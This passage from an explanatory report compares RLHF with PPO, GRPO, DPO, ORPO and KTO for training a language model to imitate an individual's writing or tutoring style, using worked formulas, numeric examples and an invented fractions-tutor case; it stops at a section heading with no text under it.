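# Whether direct preference optimisation captures style better than RLHF, and what style-match metrics miss

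## What is being compared when a model is trained to write or teach in a style?

Style imitation means making a language model write in the manner of a particular person. A columnist may want drafts that read like their own columns, and a tutoring company may want a chatbot that helps pupils the way its best tutor does. Developers can paste samples of the person's writing into a prompt, but this often falls short. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested this approach in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using six commercial models and reviews by 100 Amazon reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews by one reviewer and asked for a new one in the same manner. An attempt succeeded if the new review was closer to the originals than a cut-off that separates same-author from different-author pairs of human reviews. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, and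 the other five models each succeeded in at most 2.5%. Those models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The usual alternative is to train the model on the person's writing.

The comparison is between two families of training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to score replies, then adjusts the language model until its replies score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the scoring model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of replies, one labelled better than the other. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) are close relatives of DPO that also learn directly from labelled replies. Developers mostly use these methods to make general-purpose assistants more helpful. Whether DPO and its relatives capture a style better than RLHF depends a good deal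 on what counts as style.

### An invented example

A student adds the numerators and the denominators and writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The right answer is 5/6. The table shows the reply of the tutor whose style a model should learn, and two replies that trained models might produce instead.

| | Text | Wording | Teaching move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's real reply | "Nearly! What number do 2 and 3 both go into?" | The target | Asks a guiding question |
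| Reply A | "Nearly! The answer is 5/6, since 2 and 3 both go into 6." | Close to the tutor's | Gives the answer away |
| Reply B | "Not quite yet. Can you find a common denominator first?" | Mostly different | Asks a guiding question |

Reply A sounds like the tutor but does the student's work. Reply B leaves the student with the same work as the tutor did, but it sounds like somebody else and uses a technical term that the tutor avoided. Anyone judging which reply is closer to the tutor's style has to decide first which part of the tutor's manner matters.

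### Style and teaching voice

*Does It Capture STEL?* (Anna Wegmann and Dong Nguyen, 2021) gives the broadest and most useful definition of style for this section, which is how something is said as opposed to what is said. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) adds that, of the many choices of wording, construction and punctuation in a single text, an author's style consists of those that recur from text to text. "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament" report the same failure, but a writer who repeatedly chooses sentences like the second has a recognisable habit.

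*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) treats style as an individual's language habits and separates it from register, which varies with the situation, and genre, which varies with the format. Almost any tutor typing to a child in a chat window will write short, informal lines, so a model that learns to do this has learned the register of online tutoring and may have learned nothing about the individual tutor's style.

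Style-transfer researchers use "style" in yet another sense, to mean an adjustable attribute such as formality or politeness. Because definitions differ, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for tools that measure style, reports two overall scores. One is based on the field's existing tasks, most of which concern authorship, and the other on a definition fixed in advance. Different tools score highest on each.

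Teaching voice is a tutor's characteristic way of helping, which includes tone and the choice between hinting, questioning, correcting and explaining. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, studied 21 tutors on an online maths platform and found large differences between them on identical problems. For example, two tutors were asked to help turn the ratio 3:2 into the form 1:n. One praised the student and explained that the 2 must be divided by the same number as the 3. The other set a fill-in-the-blank equation and, when the student got it wrong, wrote "Almost, try again?"

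### Three layers

Style can be divided into three layers. The surface layer consists of visible markers such as emoji, catchphrases, punctuation and the tutor's "Nearly!" These are easy to copy, but they carry information about who is writing. Wang recounts an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. A classifier that distinguished between two students at a time was 81.5% accurate using 60 function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of") and 88.1% accurate using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

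Sentence and discourse habits, such as typical sentence length, favourite constructions and the order of points, sit a level below the markers. Wang describes two opinion columnists at one newspaper who could be told apart by their function words alone. Those words differed because the columnists argued differently. One told stories about past events and recurring people, while the other explained, using heavily modified nouns.

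The deepest layer is the choice of move, or what the writer does next. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 moves for English tutors, including hinting, flagging an error and supplying the correct answer. It labels a reply by what it is meant to accomplish, so different wordings can count as the same move. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) ranks moves by how much thinking they leave to the student, with prompts to explain near the top and bare answers at the bottom. Trained people can recognise these moves fairly reliably. Two expert coders working with Zhou and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, then 0.78 after the definitions were tightened. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yang and colleagues report 0.71 for their list.

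Other divisions are possible. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), on detecting machine-written peer reviews, uses linguistic features, discourse-level features and statistical artefacts such as word-sequence frequencies. For imitation, though, moves deserve their own layer, because the upper layers are often by-products of them. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) notes that in fiction a high count of personal pronouns reflects how characters figure in the text, and a high count of prepositions of place may come from a writer who likes to describe physical scenes. When the researchers applied the grammar of one kind of book to the content of another, they got odd hybrids that they nicknamed "vampires in space". A model can match an author's pronoun count without learning to write about people. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) suggests that models reproduce surface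 patterns more readily than rhetorical strategy or thematic coherence.

The crudest way to get the markers right is to copy them from the samples. Gemini 3 Pro, the only model that did well in Gupta and Ishihara's tests, copied heavily. Under a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples, while comparing the reviewers' own texts with one another found only 58 matches. A second prompt that strongly instructed the model not to copy reduced the number only to 690.

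### Why style is a harder target than correctness

A program can mark 5/6 right and 2/5 wrong as answers to a sum, and a model can train on those marks indefinitely. No such check exists for the tutor's reply. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer may call for an error signal, a hint, a guided revision or a direct correction, depending on the student's level, the difficulty of the task and the help already given. Reply A would suit some students, but it doesn't match this tutor, who asked a question at this point.

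Human judges do not settle the matter either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two large collections of preference judgments and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the comparisons in one and 24% in the other. In hand-checked samples, verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while errors in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%. In one case, annotators compared two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" and simply liked different poems. Developers usually resolve such splits by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found that the scoring models trained on the results favoured one side of a contested pair about as firmly as they did when all the annotators agreed.

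A majority vote has another flaw as a test of imitation, because it records what most people like and the target is what one person does. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators directly which of two machine-written texts better reflected the style of a sample. Their agreement ratio was 0.641, compared with 0.779 on which text better covered the requested content and 0.400 on which text they would use themselves. The order was the same when the same annotators repeated the exercise a month later. Even 0.641 may overstate how well they could judge style, because "both" was the most common answer throughout, and some of the agreement must have been that the two texts were hard to tell apart.

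People tend to write about the same subject in the same way, so a model trained to recognise an author may recognise the subject instead. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) tested this on Reddit posts. According to Wang's survey, a model trained to decide whether two posts shared an author scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Style and topic can be partly separated. In a study of two Greek journalists, also in Wang's survey, restricting a classifier to 22 topic-neutral measures reduced its accuracy on topic from 79.5% to chance, but its accuracy on author only from 96% to 93%. Two journalists are an easy case, though, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) questions whether anyone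 can separate style from content completely. The fractions tutor's question about 2 and 3, for example, is a teaching habit, but it is also about denominators.

### The training vocabulary

Training for style usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a set of example texts more probable. Fine-tuning on the tutor's replies would raise the probability of "Nearly!" and of the question that follows. The procedure doesn't treat the decision to ask a question as more important than the exclamation mark.

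A preference pair adds a contrast between two replies to the same prompt, one chosen and the other rejected. Lee and colleagues built their pairs from real lessons. They first fine-tuned a model on all 21 tutors together to get something like an average tutor. They then used each tutor's actual reply as the chosen one and the average model's reply as the rejected one. In one lesson, a student working out 1/2 × 3 picked the answer 1/6. The real tutor explained at some length why 1/6 is smaller than 1/2 and sent the student back to the options. The rejected reply said that option A was 3/2 and added some emoji. The two replies differ in length, tone and teaching move, and the label does not identify which difference accounts for the preference.

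The choice of rejected reply therefore matters a great deal, because the same algorithm could learn a different layer of the style depending on which reply is rejected. Suppose the tutor's fractions reply is chosen and reply A is rejected. Both begin with "Nearly!" and mention what 2 and 3 go into, so most of what is left to learn is asking instead of telling. If reply B is rejected instead, both replies make the same teaching move and differ mainly in wording. Because both replies answer the same prompt, pairs also keep the topic roughly constant, which plain examples do not.

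Most of these methods, though not ORPO, use a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. Training discourages the new model from straying far from this copy, so that learning a preference does not damage its general command of language. RLHF also needs a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any reply a numerical score, including replies no annotator saw. If the pairs differ mostly in wording, the reward model will probably learn to score wording.

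The last distinction is where the replies come from. Offline data is a fixed file completed before preference training begins. The pairs that Lee and colleagues used are offline even though a model wrote half of the replies. In online sampling, the model writes new replies during training and a scorer marks them. Yang and colleagues used recorded lessons for SFT and then switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that compares several new replies to the same prompt. Suppose the fractions model starts opening every reply with "Nearly!", even when the student is right. An offline file that contains no such reply offers no direct correction. Online sampling will produce replies with this fault, but the scorer will mark them down only if it can detect it. DPO usually works offline and RLHF online, but developers can also run DPO on newly sampled pairs, so a difference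 in results between the two methods may partly come from the source of the data.

A comparison of DPO with RLHF on style therefore has to answer two questions, which a single results table tends to combine. The first is whether the trained model asks the student for a number that 2 and 3 both go into, or has only picked up "Nearly!" The second is whether the researchers' score can distinguish those two outcomes. If the score mostly rewards shared wording, a method that produces reply A can outscore one that produces reply B and be reported as better at teaching style.

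## How do PPO-based RLHF, DPO, ORPO and KTO learn from preferences?

PPO-based RLHF, DPO, ORPO and KTO all train a language model by making some replies more probable and others less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses such methods in a single formula. For each token in a training reply, the method finds the parameter change that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so every token of the tutor's reply is weighted equally. Preference methods use a coefficient that depends on how good the reply is and can be negative. The methods differ in how they calculate the coefficient and in whether the replies come from a fixed file or from the model itself.

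Some notation will keep the formulas short. A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, and q(y) the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it, always for one particular prompt. The log-ratio of the reply is

s(y) = log p(y) − log q(y)

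with natural logarithms. Training normally starts with p equal to q, so every log-ratio starts at 0. A log-ratio of +2 means that training has made the reply about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and −3 means that the reply is now about a twentieth as probable. The formulas also need the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27.

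### Turning comparisons into scores

Annotators usually record which of two replies they prefer, without saying how good either one is. The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, or reward, r(y), and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

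P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Suppose the fractions tutor's question ("What number do 2 and 3 both go into?") has a reward of 1.5, and the reply that gives away 5/6 has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the question will win 73% of comparisons. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the prediction unchanged, a property that the derivation of DPO depends on.

Giving each reply a single score is a strong assumption, because majority preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people each rank three replies, K, L and M, consistently. Two of the three people prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K.

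If researchers always choose the tutor's own reply when building pairs, they avoid disagreements between annotators. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, that reply wins with probability 1 only if the gap in rewards is infinite, so training on such pairs can keep widening the gap until something else stops it.

RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to train its reward model. Developers typically start from a copy of the SFT model and add a layer that outputs one number for a prompt and reply. They then train it on preference pairs to minimise

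reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With rewards of 1.5 for the chosen reply and 0.5 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.313. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.313.

### The KL penalty

A language model trained only to get high scores will find whatever the reward model happens to overrate. If the tutor's replies often open with "Nearly!" and the rejected ones do not, the reward model may give high scores to anything full of "Nearly!". RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

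average r(y) − β × KL(p, q)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio s(y) over replies that the model in training generates. It is 0 when the two models match and grows as they diverge. The setting β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

Each reply's score is r(y) − β × s(y), where r(y) is its reward and s(y) is its log-ratio. A reply that repeats "Nearly!" six times might have a reward of 2, but the reference model would hardly ever write it, so its log-ratio might be 30. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 1.5 and the reply scores 0.5. A more natural reply with a reward of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 4 has a penalty of only 0.2 and scores 1.3.

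*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The right penalty strength, β, depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 and settled on 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which benefited from a weaker penalty.

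The penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages the model from imitating a tutor with unusual habits, because the reference model assigns that tutor's replies a low probability. An SFT stage on the tutor's own replies reduces this penalty by making those habits more probable in the reference model too.

### The PPO loop

Gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the model writes its replies by picking discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass from the score back through those picks. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO as a general method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

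1. **Sampling.** The model writes replies to a batch of prompts. These prompts need no preference labels.
2. **Scoring.** The reward model gives each finished reply one score, and the program credits it to the last token. Every token, including the last, also pays its share of the KL penalty.
3. **Estimating advantages.** A further network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the value model predicted.
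4. **Updating.** The program makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, within limits. It may make several passes over the same batch.
5. **Repeating.** The updated model writes a new batch, and the round begins again.

The advantage calculation is what allows PPO to give different tokens in one reply different credit. At each token, the program computes

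δ = reward at this token + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction)

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, for later rewards. Suppose the fractions model has written "Nearly!" and the value model predicts a reward of 1.0. The model then writes "The answer is", and the prediction drops to 0.4. Leaving aside the KL penalty and taking γ as 1, δ is −0.6, so the blame falls on the words that gave the answer away. The advantage adds up this δ and those of later tokens, with weights that shrink further down the reply. All this works only if the value model's predictions are good, and it must learn them during the same training run.

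The limits in step 4 come from clipping. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip forces ρ into the given range and ε is typically 0.2. If the token "What" had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising it to 0.36 brings a gain, but raising it further brings no more. If its advantage was negative, lowering it below 0.24 brings no further gain. The minimum in the formula means that a move in the wrong direction still counts in full.

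Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task it did much worse than acting at random. Language models are a different setting, but the reason for clipping still applies. Training reuses each batch of replies several times, and large changes to the model would make the batch a poor guide to what the model now writes.

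Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, but thousands of small, clipped steps could still take it a long way from where it started. The KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from the reference model over the whole run.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which keeps most of this loop but removes the value model. The value model is typically the same size as the model being trained (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), so removing it is a large saving.

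Instead of predicting the reward, GRPO has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares their scores:

advantage = (reply's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose four replies to the fractions student score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the scores would not contribute to the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that developers often sample far more replies per prompt for GRPO than for PPO, because the information in each advantage depends on the other replies in its group. Standard GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts it from the reward.

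GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. If a reply asks the tutor's question perfectly but ends with a line the tutor would never write, GRPO makes both parts more likely or both less likely. Over many samples this error should average out, since some replies will have the good question without the bad ending. PPO can in principle separate the two within a single reply.

GRPO still needs something to produce the scores. For mathematics and programming, this can be a rule that checks the answer, as it was when DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. No such rule exists for a tutor's voice, so a developer has to supply a reward model, an LLM judge or some measure of similarity, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice. Yang and colleagues' tutoring experiments use GRPO, so any difference between their results and DPO's may come from using a scorer instead of a dataset of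 preference pairs, as well as from the algorithms themselves.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective and avoids both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective has an exact solution. If a model could have any probabilities at all, the best possible one, p⋆, would be

p⋆(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal model's probability for each reply y is the reference model's probability, q(y), multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), which grows with the reward r(y). This product is then divided by Z, the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

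The proof is short. The objective is the average, over the model's own replies, of r(y) − β log(p(y)/q(y)). Substituting the formula for p⋆ turns this into

β log Z − β × KL(p, p⋆)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce KL(p, p⋆). That divergence is never negative and is 0 only when p and p⋆ are identical.

For example, suppose only two replies are possible. The reference model asks the guiding question with probability 0.2 and gives away the answer with probability 0.8, and the rewards are 1 for asking and 0 for telling. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Z is their sum, 1.344, so the optimal model asks with probability 0.405 and tells with probability 0.595. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards, it would ask more than 99.9% of the time.

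Nobody can use this solution directly on a real language model, because Z is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(y) = β × log(p⋆(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

In the two-reply case with β = 1, log Z is 0.295, and adding it to each reply's log-ratio recovers the original reward. The log-ratio for asking is log(0.405/0.2) = 0.705, which gives 0.705 + 0.295 = 1. The log-ratio for telling is −0.295, which gives −0.295 + 0.295 = 0. So the optimal model and the reference model together contain all the information in the reward.

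The troublesome Z is still there, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected]

In the example, 0.705 − (−0.295) = 1, which is the difference between the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the reward-model loss and replaced the optimal model with the model in training. The result is the DPO loss:

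DPO loss = −log σ(β × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

So β × s(y) serves as the reward, and fitting it to the pairs trains the language model at the same time. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards written this way can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry model can, provided that the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability. However, Zeng and colleagues show that training on a limited set of pairs can produce a different model from the one RLHF produces.

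Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that PPO and DPO also restrain the model differently. PPO measures the KL penalty on newly generated replies throughout training. DPO has no separate penalty term, and its connection to the KL penalty holds only at the optimal solution. During training, its loss uses the reference model only on the replies in the preference dataset.

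### A DPO update in numbers

Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1. At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If, after some training, the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected reply has −3, their implied rewards with this β are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

The gradient of the loss shows what the next update will do:

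gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters to increase what follows it. Since training moves against the gradient, the bracket pushes the chosen reply up and the rejected reply down with equal weight. The factor σ(−margin) sets the strength of the push, so DPO concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, and falls to 0.378 at a margin of 0.5. It is 0.993 at a margin of −5, where the model has the pair badly wrong, and 0.007 at +5, where it has the pair comfortably right.

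Rafailov and colleagues report that this weighting matters. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen replies and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. When summarising Reddit posts, the model trained this way repeated the word "when" over and over. Unlikelihood training also lacks a reference model, so the missing weighting may not fully explain the repetition.

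Now suppose instead that the log-ratios are −2 for the chosen reply and −7 for the rejected one. The implied rewards are −0.2 and −0.7, so the margin is again 0.5, and the loss is again 0.474. The two cases could hardly be more different for someone who wants the model to write like the tutor:

| | Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Chosen reply's probability | Rejected reply's probability | DPO loss |
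|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +2 | −3 | 7.4 times the original | 5% of the original | 0.474 |
| Case 2 | −2 | −7 | 14% of the original | 0.09% of the original | 0.474 |

In case 2, the model has become less likely to write the tutor's reply. The lost probability has gone to other replies, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any better. This can happen even though every update pushes the chosen reply's probability up, because both replies depend on the same parameters, so pushing the rejected reply's probability down can also lower the chosen one's.

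A reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so when two replies to the same prompt begin with the same words, those words contribute identical terms, which cancel in the bracket in DPO's gradient. A pair in which both replies open with "Nearly!" therefore gives DPO no direct training signal about that opening.

In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both replies in each pair and people pick the better one. Pairs for imitation usually differ because a person wrote the chosen reply. When no suitable SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen replies first, so that the reference model has been trained on similar text. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned on all 21 tutors before preference training for each one. The other defaults in the original paper are a batch of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 0.000001, with β raised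 to 0.5 for summarisation.

### ORPO

ORPO addresses a weakness of SFT, which can make rejected replies more probable even when it trains only on chosen ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies from a collection of preference pairs. The probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the chosen ones, and at times was higher. The two kinds of reply share a format, a topic and much of their vocabulary, and the SFT loss has no term that penalises the rejected one. In the same way, SFT on the tutor's replies could raise the probability of all sorts of chatty tutoring messages, including those that give away the answer.

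Hong and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to SFT itself, so that one stage of training does both jobs:

ORPO loss = −log P(chosen) + λ × (−log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)))

The first part is the ordinary SFT loss and the second is the preference term. P is the reply's length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A two-token reply with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has P = √0.36 = 0.6. The odds are P / (1 − P). Without the normalisation, using odds would add little, because whole replies have such small probabilities that the odds and the probability are almost equal. For example, a twenty-token reply with P = 0.6 has a joint probability of about 0.00004.

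If the model assigns P = 0.6 to the chosen reply and P = 0.4 to the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 2.25 and its logarithm is 0.811. The preference term is −log σ(0.811) = 0.368, and the SFT term is −log 0.6 = 0.511. With λ = 0.1, the total ORPO loss is 0.511 + 0.037 = 0.548.

Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because they wanted a mild penalty. With plain probabilities, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.405, so the preference term would be 0.511 instead of 0.368. Training would then have to lower the rejected reply's probability further to reduce the loss by the same amount. They argue that this is risky while the model is still learning the basic task, because the rejected reply contains many good words.

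How mild the penalty is follows from the gradient. Measured as a push on the log of P, the SFT part pulls the chosen reply up with a strength of 1. In the example, with λ = 0.1, the preference term adds 0.077 to that pull and pushes the rejected reply down with a strength of 0.051. The upward pull is about 21 times the downward push, where in DPO the two are equal. (The preference term's push on each reply includes a factor of 1 / (1 − P). Hong and colleagues describe this factor as speeding up learning when P is low, but it is 2.5 at P = 0.6 and 10 at P = 0.9, so it does the opposite.)

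ORPO is therefore mostly imitation with a light correction, which seems well suited to copying a tutor. The SFT part also makes DPO's case 2 less likely, because its loss rises whenever the chosen reply becomes less probable. When Hong and colleagues repeated their OPT-350M experiment using ORPO with a λ of 1, the chosen replies gained about as much probability as under SFT, while the rejected replies became less probable. For larger models they used a λ between 0.1 and 0.25, which gives the preference term less weight.

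ORPO needs no reference model, so it has no KL penalty. Only the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term in its loss keeps the model near sensible text. That term constrains the model more if the tutor left thousands of replies than if there are only fifty.

### KTO

DPO and ORPO both need two replies to the same prompt. KTO works with single replies labelled good or bad, so it can use the simpler data many organisations have, such as a log of chatbot messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on some of them. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more sharply than gains, and are affected less by each further gain or loss.

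KTO applies this to log-ratios. Its loss for a single reply is

good reply: λD × [1 − σ(β × (s(y) − z₀))]

bad reply: λU × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − s(y)))]

The reference point is z₀, and λD and λU weight good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") replies separately. The loss falls as a good reply's log-ratio rises above z₀ or a bad reply's log-ratio drops below it.

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, so KTO compares each reply's gain with that of a typical reply. Measuring this divergence would require sampling new replies, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch from the file, pairs each prompt with the reply to a different prompt, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with 0. For instance, it might pair the fractions question with the tutor's reply about turning 3:2 into 1:n.

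Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point discourages crude solutions. If the model simply makes "Nearly!" more probable after every prompt, the log-ratios of mismatched replies also rise, z₀ rises with them, and the loss on the good reply hardly falls. To reduce that loss much, the model has to make the reply more probable specifically after its own prompt. This can also hinder imitation, because an author's style recurs from text to text, so learning it properly would raise z₀ too. The harm is probably limited, because training treats z₀ as a constant at each step, so it affects the size of each example's update but not its direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that developers can set z₀ to 0 when SFT on the same good replies comes first, as is common when training for style.

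The two DPO cases can also be scored with KTO, setting β to 0.1, z₀ to 1 and both weights to 1. In case 1, with log-ratios of +2 for the good reply and −3 for the bad one, the losses are 0.475 on the good reply and 0.401 on the bad. In case 2, with log-ratios of −2 and −7, they are 0.574 and 0.310. KTO's loss on the good reply rises when that reply becomes less likely, whereas DPO's loss is the same in both cases. But the lower loss on the bad reply offsets most of that rise, so KTO's total only moves from 0.876 to 0.884. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the implied rewards of good and bad replies can both fall under KTO if the learning rate is too high.

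KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. It gives a reply the most weight when the log-ratio is near z₀ and almost none when it is far away on either side. If β × (s(y) − z₀) is −5 for a reply labelled good, σ's slope is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the centre. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 nearly its full weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as protection against wrong labels, since a reply labelled good may well be mislabelled if the model gives it such a low probability. They concede that KTO could also ignore replies that are hard to learn but important. These might include a tutor's oddest and most characteristic replies.

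The weights λD and λU allow for unequal numbers of good and bad replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λD × (number of good replies) is between 1 and 1.5 times λU × (number of bad replies). A company with 200 replies by its best tutor and 2,000 generic chatbot replies could set λU to 1 and λD to between 10 and 15. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good replies, set λD to 13.33, and still got a better model than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. GPT-4 judged the models on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, so the result is evidence that KTO can handle unbalanced data, but it doesn't show whether a tenth of an author's texts would be enough to learn their style.

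KTO's other defaults are a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000005, several times higher than is usual for DPO. Removing the reference point, z₀, from the loss lowered scores by about four percentage points on a set of maths problems and by a similar amount on a set of reasoning tasks, which suggests that z₀ is generally useful.

### What each method needs

Raheja and Pochhi sort these methods by the preference model each assumes, what restrains the trained model, and where the replies come from. Their theorem covers only DPO and two similar methods, so they go too far in describing all of the methods as special cases of one formula for pairs. The formula compares the log-ratios of two replies, but KTO doesn't use pairs and ORPO has no reference model to supply log-ratios.

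The methods differ more clearly in the memory and computation they need. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory for PPO-based RLHF: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. For DPO, Zeng and colleagues count only the model in training, whereas Hong and colleagues also count the reference model and point out that ORPO halves the computation by not using one. Both counts can be right, because the reference model and the file of replies never change, so a developer can compute the reference probabilities once, store them and unload the model.

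The most relevant difference between these methods for imitation is the data they need. A tutoring company's records contain the tutor's replies but seldom a worse reply to the same student at the same moment, so DPO and ORPO usually need rejected replies from another source, such as another model. KTO can use bad replies from different conversations, but the good and bad replies may then differ in topic as well as style.

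| Method | Training data | Models in memory | Writes new replies during training? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Four: trained, reference, reward and value models | Yes | β (0.0325 to 0.05 in one set of experiments), clipping range ε (0.2), learning rates |
| GRPO | Prompts and a source of scores | Trained and reference models, plus any model that gives the scores | Yes, several per prompt | Group size, β, ε |
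| DPO | Preference pairs | Trained and reference models, or the trained model alone with stored reference probabilities | No | β (0.1), learning rate (0.000001) |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | Trained model | No | λ (0.1 to 0.25) |
| KTO | Single replies labelled good or bad | Trained and reference models | No | β (0.1), λD and λU (1 each if the data are balanced), learning rate (0.000005) |

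## Is there reason to expect DPO and RLHF to differ on style?

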